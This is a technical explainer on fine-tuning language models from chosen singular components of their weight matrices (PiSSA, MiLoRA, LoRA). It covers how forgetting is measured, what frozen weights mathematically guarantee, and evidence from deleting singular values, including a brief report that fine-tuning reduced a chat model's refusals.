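# Fine-tuning the largest or smallest singular components of a model's weights: what is forgotten and what frozen weights protect

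## Weight matrices, adapters and how forgetting is measured

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. A company might take a language model trained on much of the public web and train it again on medical notes or solved mathematics problems. The new training usually works, but it also usually makes the model worse at tasks it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a chat model, it can also affect safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

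Most of what a language model has learned is stored in its weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into components ordered from strongest to weakest. An engineer can then start fine-tuning from some of these components and hold the rest fixed. The question is whether the choice of components determines how much the model forgets.

Two 2024 papers start from nearly the same premise but recommend training opposite parts of a weight matrix. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang) trains the principal components, the directions in which the matrix stretches its input most, because changing them directly should fit new data faster and better. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues) also treats the principal components as carrying the essence of the pretrained knowledge, so it freezes them and trains the weakest, or minor, components. Each paper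 reported better task accuracy for its own choice.

Both teams assume that a component's strength is a fair guide to how much it matters, which is open to doubt. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the rare, "long-tail" information in the weakest components needs preserving as much as the main information in the strongest. They recommend training the intermediate components.

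### What the singular components of a matrix are

A layer in a network multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a weight matrix W to produce another list, y = Wx. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each block contains several such matrices. The query, key, value and output matrices belong to the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text. The others belong to a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. In Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta used in much of this research, a query matrix has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers.

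SVD rewrites the matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one component, with an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, the singular value. The input directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The singular values are never negative and by convention are ordered from largest to smallest. Applying a component to an input x multiplies the amount of x that lies along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The results for all components add up to exactly Wx.

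A two-by-two case is small enough to check by hand:

```
( 6  -4 )     ( 5  -5 )     (  1   1 )
( 4  -6 )  =  ( 5  -5 )  +  ( -1  -1 )
```

The first matrix on the right is the principal component, with singular value 10. It takes the input (1, −1) to (10, 10), which is ten times as long. The second matrix is the minor component, with singular value 2, and it takes (1, 1) to (2, −2). Each component maps the other's input direction to zero.

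The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, here 100 + 4 = 104. The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm, a common measure of a matrix's overall size. The principal component therefore accounts for about 96% of the matrix's squared size. But if nearly all the inputs that reach this layer in practice point along (1, 1), then nearly everything the layer does passes through the "minor" component. A singular value measures how strongly the matrix would amplify an input along a given direction, not how often such inputs occur or what the rest of the network does with the output.

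Real weight matrices are less lopsided than this toy example. Meng and colleagues plot the singular values of the first query matrix in Llama 2 7B, which fall from around 20 to around 1 within the first 128 of 4096. They suspect that middle layers have a more even spread, and norms that Wang and colleagues measured in the model's 16th layer are consistent with this. By arithmetic from those norms, the top 64 components are individually large but together hold only about 20% of the squared size of the query matrix and about 7% of that of the feed-forward "down" matrix.

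### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training starts from the pretrained values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the new data. Each task then has its own complete set of weights, which is a burden for a model as large as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper route. They hypothesised that the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few components suffice to describe it. LoRA therefore freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

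W = W₀ + BA

The adapter is the pair (B, A). If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank r, which is a small number. For a 4096-wide square matrix at rank 64, B and A together hold 64 × (4096 + 4096) = 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of what full fine-tuning would change.

At the start, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. After training, the user can add the scaled product to W₀, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. With r = 4 and adapters on only the query and value matrices, the file stored for each GPT-3 task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

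Meng and colleagues start the adapter from something already in the matrix because they think that starting B at zero may make early training steps move in unhelpful directions. The gradient for A, which determines how A changes, contains B as a factor, so it is zero at the first step. The gradient for B contains A, which is random.

### How PiSSA and MiLoRA split the matrix

PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's shape and change only the starting point. Pick a slice s of r components from the SVD. Write Uₛ for the matrix whose columns are their output directions, Vₛ for the one whose columns are their input directions, and Σₛ for the diagonal matrix of their singular values. The adapter starts as

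B = UₛΣₛ^(1/2), A = Σₛ^(1/2)Vₛᵀ

and whatever remains stays frozen:

W_res = W − UₛΣₛVₛᵀ

Any protection would have to come from this frozen residual. Taking the square root of the singular values splits their magnitude equally between B and A. (Meng and colleagues write their inputs as rows, so their A and B are swapped.) Quercia and colleagues give a general form in which the slice can start anywhere in the ordered list. Starting at the top gives PiSSA, and taking the last r components gives MiLoRA.

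As in LoRA, the model is unchanged at the start, but here BA is not zero. It equals UₛΣₛVₛᵀ, the part of W missing from the residual, so W_res + BA = W. This holds only if BA is not rescaled, so both papers set α equal to r, which makes LoRA's scaling constant equal to one.

In the two-by-two example at rank one, PiSSA would train the component with singular value 10 and freeze the one with singular value 2. MiLoRA would do the reverse. For a matrix 4096 wide in both directions, at rank 64, the division looks like this, counting components from the strongest:

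| Method | Adapter starts from | Frozen during training |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Zero (random A, zero B) | The whole pretrained matrix |
| PiSSA | Components 1–64 | Components 65–4096 |
| Intermediate slice (one example) | Components 2017–2080 | Components 1–2016 and 2081–4096 |
| MiLoRA | Components 4033–4096 | Components 1–4032 |

Each of the four rows has 524,288 trainable parameters. PiSSA and MiLoRA both freeze 4032 of the 4096 components (over 98%), so the number of frozen components cannot explain any difference in what the model forgets.

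PiSSA and MiLoRA move some of the pretrained matrix's singular components into the adapter and freeze the rest. Removing a LoRA adapter therefore restores the original model, but removing a trained PiSSA adapter leaves the matrix without its 64 strongest components. Fine-tuning changes the weights by B′A′ − BA, the trained adapter product minus the starting one. Meng and colleagues recommend storing that difference as an ordinary LoRA adapter of twice the rank, which users can attach to the original model or remove.

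The construction also lets training turn B and A away from their starting directions and towards any others, including those of the frozen components. Wang and colleagues considered a strict rule that would keep the adapter at right angles to the principal part, but chose to steer it only through its starting point because this was simpler and more flexible.

The starting values of the factors also affect how fast the matrix changes. PiSSA's factors start large because they contain the square roots of large singular values, while MiLoRA's start small. A step of a given size in B changes the product BA in proportion to the size of A. With the same learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step), PiSSA will therefore tend to change the matrix more in its first steps, regardless of what knowledge its components hold. If PiSSA then forgets more, the cause could be the choice of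 components or the larger change to the matrix.

*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) offers a reason to leave the principal components alone besides protecting them. It reports that a new task can largely reuse these components of the pretrained weights, while the minor ones need more task-specific change. The evidence is a measure of overlap that falls steadily from the largest singular values to the smallest. This fits MiLoRA's advice, but some of the low overlap could come from instability rather than the needs of the task. Neighbouring singular values near the bottom can lie very close together, and then even a slight change to the matrix can change their singular directions a lot.

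### How researchers measure forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to catastrophic forgetting in 1989, when they trained small networks on one task and then on another and saw performance on the first collapse. The most direct way to measure forgetting is still to test the model on old tasks before and after fine-tuning and report the drop in accuracy. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, cites a language model whose score on the social-science part of MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, fell from 36.18% to 26.06% after continual training, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

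Accuracy can also miss a good deal. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and tested it on the harder questions in ARC, a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark. Accuracy went from 54.1% to 52.0%, which looks like almost nothing. Yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions. On nearly a third of them its answer had changed, and gains in some places had hidden losses in others. (Some of those changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, which few people would call forgetting.)

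Kalajdzievski's remedy was to compare the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model instead of with the correct answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Let p be the pretrained model's probabilities at some point in a text, and q those of the fine-tuned model. The forgetting loss is the cross-entropy between them, averaged over many positions in the text:

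forgetting loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. Add and subtract Σ p(y) log p(y), and the expression splits in two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The first term on the right is the entropy of the pretrained predictions, which measures how uncertain the pretrained model was. Fine-tuning cannot affect it, so only the second term measures change. That term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

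Suppose the pretrained model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of this distribution, using natural logarithms, is about 0.80, which is also the forgetting loss of a model that has forgotten nothing. If fine-tuning shifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss rises to about 0.99, of which 0.18 is divergence.

So the measure has a floor above zero, which depends on both the pretrained model and the test text. A single forgetting loss means little unless the floor is known. Wang and colleagues report losses of 2.54 for MiLoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA on one model and one text. The gap of 3.53 is a real difference in divergence, but the ratio of the losses, about 2.4, understates how much more PiSSA forgot, because both losses include the floor. The true ratio is unknown because their table has no entry for the untouched model.

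The split is exact for the version that Wang and colleagues use, where the target is the pretrained model's full set of probabilities. Kalajdzievski describes the target as the pretrained model's predicted next token. If that means only the most likely token, the loss still starts above zero, because the pretrained model never gives that token a probability of one. But the starting value is no longer the minimum, since a fine-tuned model could reach a lower loss by giving the same tokens higher probabilities.

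The choice of text also affects what the loss measures. Both teams compute it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so it tests encyclopedic knowledge reasonably well but programming, for example, poorly. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses the loss on the pretraining data, with the actual next token as the target. The rise in that loss begins at zero, which makes it easier to interpret, but improvement on some passages can again cancel deterioration on others.

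None of these numbers directly measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. To test this, Kalajdzievski read the responses to 50 harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set. The original chat model refused 32 of them. After LoRA fine-tuning at rank 8, it refused 24 when trained on recent news articles and 16 when trained on OpenOrca. Fifty prompts judged by hand are a small sample, but the news-trained model, which refused more often than the OpenOrca one, had deteriorated more on the ARC questions. Training data that does more harm to knowledge can therefore do less harm to refusals, and a method that scores well on one needs a separate test on the other.

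## What freezing part of a matrix guarantees mathematically

The frozen residual W_res does not change during PiSSA or MiLoRA training, but the layer uses W_res + BA, and BA can gain components in the frozen directions. Below, B₀ and A₀ are the starting factors, and B and A are their values at any later point.

The adapter could even cancel a frozen component. Take a small matrix whose singular directions lie along the coordinate axes:

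W = diag(10, 1, 0.1)

"diag" means a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A rank-one MiLoRA adapter BA starts from the third component, which leaves the frozen matrix W_res = diag(10, 1, 0). If training changed BA to diag(−10, 0, 0), the sum W_res + BA would be diag(0, 1, 0). W_res would still contain the strongest component, but the adapter would cancel its effect on the layer's output. Training is unlikely to go that far, because the damage would usually raise the training loss, but freezing does not rule it out.

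### The limit on rank

Because W_res is the same before and after training, it cancels out of the change to the layer:

ΔW = (W_res + BA) − (W_res + B₀A₀) = BA − B₀A₀

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. BA and B₀A₀ each have rank at most r. In LoRA, B₀ is zero, so the change is BA, with rank at most r. In PiSSA and MiLoRA, the change is BA − B₀A₀. The rank of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two ranks, so this change has rank at most 2r. This is why the ordinary LoRA adapter that Meng and colleagues build from a trained PiSSA adapter needs twice the rank. The higher limit gives PiSSA and MiLoRA no extra freedom, because −B₀A₀ is fixed before training begins.

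Limiting the rank of the change guarantees that the matrix's output stays exactly the same for some input directions. In a matrix 4,096 wide with r = 64, the change has rank at most 128, so at least 3,968 of 4,096 perpendicular input directions are unaffected. LoRA with the same r leaves at least 4,032 unaffected, while full fine-tuning gives no such guarantee.

However, training determines which input directions are unaffected, and freezing the principal components does not guarantee that their directions are among them. A real input mixes many directions, so its output changes if it lies even partly along an affected one. Even a rank-one change can be arbitrarily large, because limiting rank does not limit size. The guarantee also holds only for a single layer that receives the same inputs as before, and later layers receive different inputs once earlier layers have changed.

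### The first training step

Rank counts the directions that can change. To see which ones do, follow a single step of gradient descent.

Let G be the gradient of the loss for W, a matrix of the same shape as W. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight increases. Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. An adapter method can change only B and A, whose gradients are GA₀ᵀ and B₀ᵀG by the chain rule. After one step,

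B₁ = B₀ − ηGA₀ᵀ

A₁ = A₀ − ηB₀ᵀG

Multiply B₁ by A₁ and subtract B₀A₀:

ΔW₁ = −η(GA₀ᵀA₀ + B₀B₀ᵀG) + η²GA₀ᵀB₀ᵀG

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.) The last term matters little at first because it contains the square of the learning rate, which is small.

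For an adapter that starts from a slice s of the singular components, A₀ᵀA₀ equals VₛΣₛVₛᵀ and B₀B₀ᵀ equals UₛΣₛUₛᵀ. The term GA₀ᵀA₀ therefore depends only on the part of an input that lies along the slice's input directions, but its output can point in any direction. The term B₀B₀ᵀG produces output only along the slice's output directions, but it can act on any input, including inputs along the frozen components.

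The effect is easier to count in the matrix's own singular directions. Let Gᵢⱼ be the part of the gradient that links input direction vⱼ to output direction uᵢ. Leaving out the η² term, the first step changes the corresponding entry of W by −ηcᵢⱼGᵢⱼ, where

- cᵢⱼ = σᵢ + σⱼ if both directions belong to the slice
- cᵢⱼ = σᵢ if only the output direction belongs to it
- cᵢⱼ = σⱼ if only the input direction belongs to it
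- cᵢⱼ = 0 if neither does

With 4,096 components and r = 64, the step can change 520,192 entries. Only 4,096 of them, less than 1%, lie entirely inside the slice. Each of the others links a trainable direction to a frozen one.

Wang and colleagues expect MiLoRA to preserve knowledge because its adapter starts in a subspace orthogonal to the principal components. However, the adapter generally leaves that subspace after one step. Entries that join two frozen directions do not change to first order in η, but the η² term does change them, and it matters more as the factors move away from their initial values.

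LoRA starts with B₀ at zero, so its first gradient step changes the weights by −ηGA₀ᵀA₀. This change acts only on the part of an input that lies along r random directions, and its output can point in any direction. Each random direction overlaps slightly with every singular component, so LoRA does not single out any part of the matrix to protect or change.

### The same learning rate gives different steps

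The coefficients cᵢⱼ depend on the slice's singular values. In diag(10, 1, 0.1), a PiSSA adapter on the first component changes that component's diagonal entry by 20η times the gradient there, while a MiLoRA adapter on the third component changes that component's entry by 0.2η times its gradient. If the two gradients are equal, PiSSA's step is 100 times as large at the same learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound by comparing PiSSA with an initialisation that uses the same principal directions but sets all their singular values to one. To leading order, PiSSA's first step is at least σᵣ times as large as the first step from that initialisation, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value in the slice. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained their models with the AdamW optimiser.

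Adam divides the gradient of each entry by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step that estimate is just the size of the gradient itself, so every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by about η, up or down. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) uses this sign-only rule as a stand-in for Adam. With it, the main part of the first step becomes

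ΔW₁ ≈ −η( sign(GA₀ᵀ)A₀ + B₀ sign(B₀ᵀG) )

Now A₀ and B₀ each appear once instead of twice. They contain the square roots of the singular values, so the step grows with √σ instead of σ, and PiSSA's lead in the toy matrix shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) likewise finds that Adam allows a wider range of starting scales than plain gradient descent, and attributes this to Adam's gradient normalisation.

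Adam keeps each term inside the slice on one side, because A₀ and B₀ are still factors. On the open side, it can change directions that plain gradient descent would leave alone. Suppose one column of GA₀ᵀ is (3, 1). This column is perpendicular to the output direction (1, −3), so plain gradient descent would not change the weights in that direction. Adam replaces the column with its signs, (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to (1, −3), so its step does.

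AdamW's weight decay shrinks the trainable numbers slightly at every step. In LoRA this pulls BA towards zero, which moves the layer back towards its pretrained state. In PiSSA and MiLoRA, BA starts as a piece of the pretrained matrix, so shrinking it moves the layer further away from that state. The effect can be tiny. With Zhang and colleagues' settings (decay 0.1, learning rate 0.00001, 500 steps), decay alone would shrink BA by about 0.1%. Meng and colleagues used no weight decay.

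Changing LoRA's scaling constant also changes the training step without changing which singular components are selected. *Make LoRA Great Again* (2025) shows that, for adapters that start from singular components, the effective gradient grows in proportion to this constant, even when the starting matrix is the same.

These differences appear when researchers tune the learning rate separately for each method. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on mathematics with LoRA and nine variants. The best learning rates for PiSSA and LoRA differed by a factor of ten. With each method at its best rate, all ten finished within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in rates to the maximum curvature of the loss, which is larger for PiSSA than for LoRA at the start of training. Classical theory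 calls for a smaller learning rate when this curvature is larger. The derivation above also suggests a smaller rate for PiSSA, because larger factors turn a given change in B or A into a larger change in W.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Variants that change LoRA's starting point helped at small learning rates such as 0.00001, but at larger ones they failed to match LoRA's best score. A comparison at one shared learning rate can therefore favour either LoRA or the variants, depending on the rate.

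The size of the first step does not fully explain the differences in stability. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of PiSSA and MiLoRA that kept the starting directions but set the singular values to one, and both were more stable under RLVR than the originals. The formula gives a good reason for PiSSA's improvement but hardly any for MiLoRA's. At rank 16, the norm of MiLoRA's starting product B₀A₀ averaged 5.11, and sixteen singular values of one would give a norm of 4, so the change reduced the typical singular value by only about a fifth. MiLoRA's improvement might come from a few layers with unusually large minor components, or from something later in training.

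### A leak into the frozen directions

Go back to W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) with a MiLoRA adapter on the third component. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.316, so the factors start as

B₀ = (0, 0, 0.316)ᵀ, A₀ = (0, 0, 0.316)

Now suppose that training moves the first entry of each from 0 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. The new product is

```
        ( 0.09    0   0.095 )
BA  =   ( 0       0   0     )
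        ( 0.095   0   0.1   )
```

Adding the frozen residual gives the matrix that the layer now uses:

```
               ( 10.09   0   0.095 )
W_res + BA  =  ( 0       1   0     )
               ( 0.095   0   0.1   )
```

The third component's own entry is still 0.1. Every change is in the first row or the first column, which belong to the strongest, supposedly frozen component. An input of (1, 0, 0) used to give (10, 0, 0) and now gives (10.09, 0, 0.095).

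The two entries of 0.095 are the one-sided terms from the first-step formula, each the product of a movement (0.3) and a starting value (0.316). The 0.09 in the corner is the product of two movements (0.3 × 0.3) and joins two frozen directions. If the movements had been a tenth as large, the 0.095s would have shrunk to 0.0095 but the 0.09 to 0.0009. Leakage between frozen directions is therefore slight early in training but can later become about as large as the one-sided terms. The change has rank two although the adapter has rank one, so this example reaches the 2r limit.

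A change of 0.3 is large for one weight, but possible. At a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam could produce it in about 1,000 steps if every step moved the weight in the same direction.

How far real adapters drift has to be measured, and Quercia and colleagues did find changes in the frozen components of an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that PiSSA and MiLoRA updates stay concentrated around the components they started from, but their figure's caption defines the update as the scaled product BA, without subtracting the starting product. If they computed it that way, an adapter that had learned nothing would look perfectly concentrated, because BA would still be the original slice. The figure also shows only the entries that connect each input direction to its own output direction, so in the example above it would include the 0.09 but neither of the 0.095s.

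### What a change costs on old inputs

A change to the weights matters for old abilities only through what it does to the layer's outputs on old inputs. For an input x, the output moves by ΔWx. Average the squared length of this movement over the old inputs:

expected disturbance = E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), where C = E[xxᵀ]

E is the average over old inputs, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C is the uncentred activation covariance (the second moment), which measures how strongly the old inputs point along each direction. The average input is not subtracted, because ΔW acts on it too.

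If the old inputs are equally strong in every direction, C is the identity matrix and the disturbance is the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW. Judging damage by the size of the weight change alone assumes that this condition holds.

We can change W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) directly by lowering its largest singular value from 10 to 9.9 or by raising its smallest from 0.1 to 2.1. When C is the identity, the squared change in the old outputs is 0.1² = 0.01 for the first change and 2² = 4 for the second. If the old inputs are instead strong along the first direction and almost absent along the third, with C = diag(100, 1, 0.001), the results are 0.01 × 100 = 1 and 4 × 0.001 = 0.004. The first change now affects the old outputs more, even though W and both changes are the same as before.

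| Change to diag(10, 1, 0.1) | Cost when C is the identity | Cost when C = diag(100, 1, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value from 10 to 9.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Smallest value from 0.1 to 2.1 | 4 | 0.004 |
| The leak in the worked example | 0.026 | 1.71 |

An engineer cannot determine from the singular values of W alone which change is harmless, because that also depends on C, which comes from the data.

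In practice, strong components may well tend to line up with common inputs. The gradient for W on a single input is an output error multiplied by that input, so directions that are common among the inputs influence the weights more. The table's last column shows this case, where MiLoRA's reasoning works best. Even a twentyfold increase in the weakest component does almost no harm there.

But in that situation, the leak from a MiLoRA adapter on the weakest component does more damage than trimming the strongest component directly. The small entries that leaked into the first column act on the inputs that the layer receives most often. An engineer who wants the benefit of harmless minor directions has to keep the adapter in them throughout training, because it can leave them even if it starts there.

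The formula treats all output changes of equal size as equally harmful, although later layers may cancel one and amplify another. It also covers only one layer at a time. Quercia and colleagues took a related measurement by passing 100 samples of the pretraining data through a model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the layer outputs. The differences between slices were clearer in the outputs than in the weights. Some later methods use recorded activations to shape the update.

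### Recovering the old model and retaining its behaviour

"Frozen weights preserve the pretrained model" can mean that removing the adapter recovers the old model, or that the model retains its old behaviour while the adapter is running. Freezing helps with the first but does not ensure the second.

Removing a LoRA adapter recovers the old model, but with PiSSA and MiLoRA the user also needs the starting factors or a copy of the original weights. Meng and colleagues note that someone who receives only the trained factors must repeat the SVD to reconstruct the residual. In their timings, an exact SVD took about 435 seconds, while a faster approximate version, which can introduce slight errors, took between 4 and 23 seconds. Storing the change as a LoRA adapter of rank 2r avoids having to repeat the SVD.

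Their compressed version, QPiSSA, also loses exact recovery, but for a different reason. It stores the residual with only 4 bits per number, so adding back the original principal components only approximates W. Keeping a copy of the original weights solves this problem too, as it does for full fine-tuning. Recovery depends on what people keep on disk, so a method can allow exact recovery even when the running model has forgotten a great deal.

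Kalajdzievski's safety test shows that a model's behavior can change even when its original weights are frozen. With a LoRA adapter trained on OpenOrca switched on, the chat model refused only half as many harmful requests as it did originally, though removing the adapter would have restored the original model.

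## Evidence from removing or rescaling singular components

PiSSA and MiLoRA are both based on the assumption that the components of a weight matrix with the largest singular values carry most of the pretrained model's knowledge. A researcher can test this by setting some singular values to zero, rebuilding the matrix and running the model again. This involves no training, so learning rates and adapter drift can't affect the result.

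Deleting the components with the smallest singular values changes a matrix least. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the matrix that keeps W's r largest components is closer to W, in Frobenius norm, than any other matrix of rank r. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values. For W = diag(10, 1, 0.1), deleting the last component gives a squared distance of 0.01, compared with a squared norm of 101.01 for W.

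Real weight matrices have thousands of weak components, though, and they add up. Keeping only the 64 strongest components of the feed-forward down matrix that Wang and colleagues measured would discard about 93% of its squared size. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes another kind of fine-tuning adapter, uses the theorem to argue against assuming in advance that these weaker components are negligible. If size were all that mattered, removing this much of a matrix would ruin the layer.

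### LASER and the idea that minor components are noise

LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), a method from December 2023, deletes the weaker singular components of chosen weight matrices in a trained transformer. Performance often held up until well over 90% of a matrix's components were removed. Some deletions made the model much more accurate, mostly those in the feed-forward matrices of later layers.

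Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) note in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* that LASER's gains on reasoning and question answering depended on a careful choice of layer and matrix. A search over many layers will find the matrices where deletion helps, and these may be quite unlike the typical matrix. Luan and colleagues suggest that the weak components in those matrices were contributing competing or noisy answers, and that removing them allowed the model to give the right answer. If so, the gains do not prove that the model reasons only with its strong components.

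LASER encouraged the view that minor components are noise, or "long-tail" information that the model rarely needs, and MiLoRA builds on this view. Overwriting these components is harmless if they are only noise, but if they store rare facts, the model loses those facts. This is why Quercia and colleagues want to protect the weakest components too. A higher average score does not show which description is right, because a model can lose some rare facts and still answer more questions correctly overall.

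Weak components might also support some of the model's routine internal functions. Luan and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Cancedda, which found that weak directions in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens matter for attention sinks. Attention sinks are positions in the text that draw a lot of attention whatever they contain.

### Comparing trained matrices with random ones

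In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used random matrices as the baseline for judging whether a component is noise. They examined BERT, an older model that fills in missing words; Pythia-410M, a small research model; and Llama-3.1-8B.

Before training, a weight matrix holds random numbers. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large matrix of this kind. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, then nearly all its singular values lie between

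s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

Values outside this range are a sign that training has changed the matrix in an organised way.

The smallest singular value expected by chance depends strongly on the matrix's shape. With s = 0.02, a random 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has singular values from 0 to 1.28. A random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the shape of a feed-forward matrix in Pythia-410M, has them from 0.64 to 1.92. A singular value of 0.3 would be ordinary in the square matrix, but in the rectangular one it is well below the random range, so training must have lowered it.

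A small singular value can be the result of learning. Staats and colleagues explain that many singular values in a square matrix start close to zero and stay there. In a rectangular matrix, every singular value starts away from zero, and training can shrink one so that its direction counts for less. Applying MiLoRA to every matrix in a transformer treats these two kinds of minor component alike.

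In all three models, the query matrices had more and larger outliers at the top than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the random range. In Pythia, a late block had many more large outliers than an early one. Outliers at the bottom appeared in both of Pythia's feed-forward matrices, the up- and down-projections. In Llama, they appeared in the up- and gate projections but not in the down-projection. They also appeared in Llama's key and value matrices, which are not square.

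### Whether the outliers line up with the data

An unusual singular value might still have nothing to do with the text a model reads. Staats and colleagues therefore compared the input directions of each matrix with its activation covariance. Here they subtracted the average input first, so the matrix records variation around the average. For each singular direction vₖ they took the best match among the covariance matrix's own principal directions fⱼ:

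overlap = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ)

An overlap of 1 means that the two directions coincide. In 768 dimensions, the width of BERT, a random direction's best match would have an overlap of a little over 0.1. In one BERT up-projection, the outliers at both ends of the range of singular values scored above 0.5, while the directions inside the random range scored much lower. In Pythia and Llama, overlap was also high wherever the singular values fell outside the random range.

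In Pythia's published training checkpoints, the strongest directions in the tenth block were already aligning with the data after 1,000 updates, while the weakest directions of the up- and down-projections did so only late in pretraining. Staats and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning more sophisticated concepts by then, though the overlap does not show what the directions encode. The pattern also varies with depth, since the weakest directions of the down-projection in Pythia's fifteenth block had no such overlap.

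The measure has a gap. It records whether a singular direction matches some principal direction of the inputs, and ignores how much the inputs vary along that direction. A perfect match with a direction in which the inputs hardly vary would also score 1. Under the disturbance formula from the previous section, deleting component i changes the layer's output by

σᵢ² × vᵢᵀCvᵢ

on average, where vᵢᵀCvᵢ is the strength of the inputs along vᵢ. A component with singular value 0.3 can matter as much as one with 1.2, but only if the inputs along it are 16 times as strong in squared size. High overlap makes this possible without showing that it happens, so Staats and colleagues went on to delete components.

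### Deleting a tenth of the spectrum at a time

They ranked the singular values of each Pythia matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. They then deleted one group from every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

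| Matrix type in Pythia-410M | Values outside the random range (block 10) | Effect of deletion on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | At the top | Greatest for the strongest tenth, then fading towards the weakest |
| Attention output | None to speak of | Mild overall, and mostly from the strongest components |
| Up- and down-projection | At both ends | Greatest for the strongest tenth, but the weakest tenth matters more than middle ones |

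The strongest tenth of the singular components mattered most in every type of matrix, which supports the premise that PiSSA and MiLoRA share. MiLoRA also assumes that importance falls steadily from the strongest components to the weakest. This held for the query, key and value matrices but not for the up- and down-projections, where deleting the smallest singular values did more harm than deleting larger ones from the middle of the range, even though it changed the matrix less.

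This fits the recommendation by Quercia and colleagues to train intermediate components, but only for the feed-forward matrices, and Pythia-410M is very small by current standards. For Llama-3.1-8B, Staats and colleagues had the overlaps but no deletion results.

The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, published at NeurIPS 2025, keeps the main result that deleting singular values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than deleting values inside it. It also adds a simplified linear model to explain how directions with small singular values can carry more information than directions with larger ones.

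Staats and colleagues reasonably treat agreement with the random range as a sign that little learning took place, but one of their experiments shows that a network can still need components that agree with it. They trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the other 46%. They then deleted singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The normal network still scored 50%, while the one with random layers fell to chance level.

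The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had adapted to their exact outputs. A component of the weights can therefore look like pure noise even though the rest of the network depends on it. MiLoRA may be overwriting such components.

### Deleting components before and after fine-tuning

LASER improved some scores by deleting weak components, but Hsu and colleagues had found in 2022 that weak components were important when they compressed language models. Staats and colleagues noticed that Hsu's team had fine-tuned its models before compressing them, whereas the LASER experiments involved no fine-tuning. They proposed that fine-tuning makes weak components important.

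To test this, they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the spread of five repeated runs, while deleting it afterwards made accuracy drop sharply. Deleting the largest tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy to near chance.

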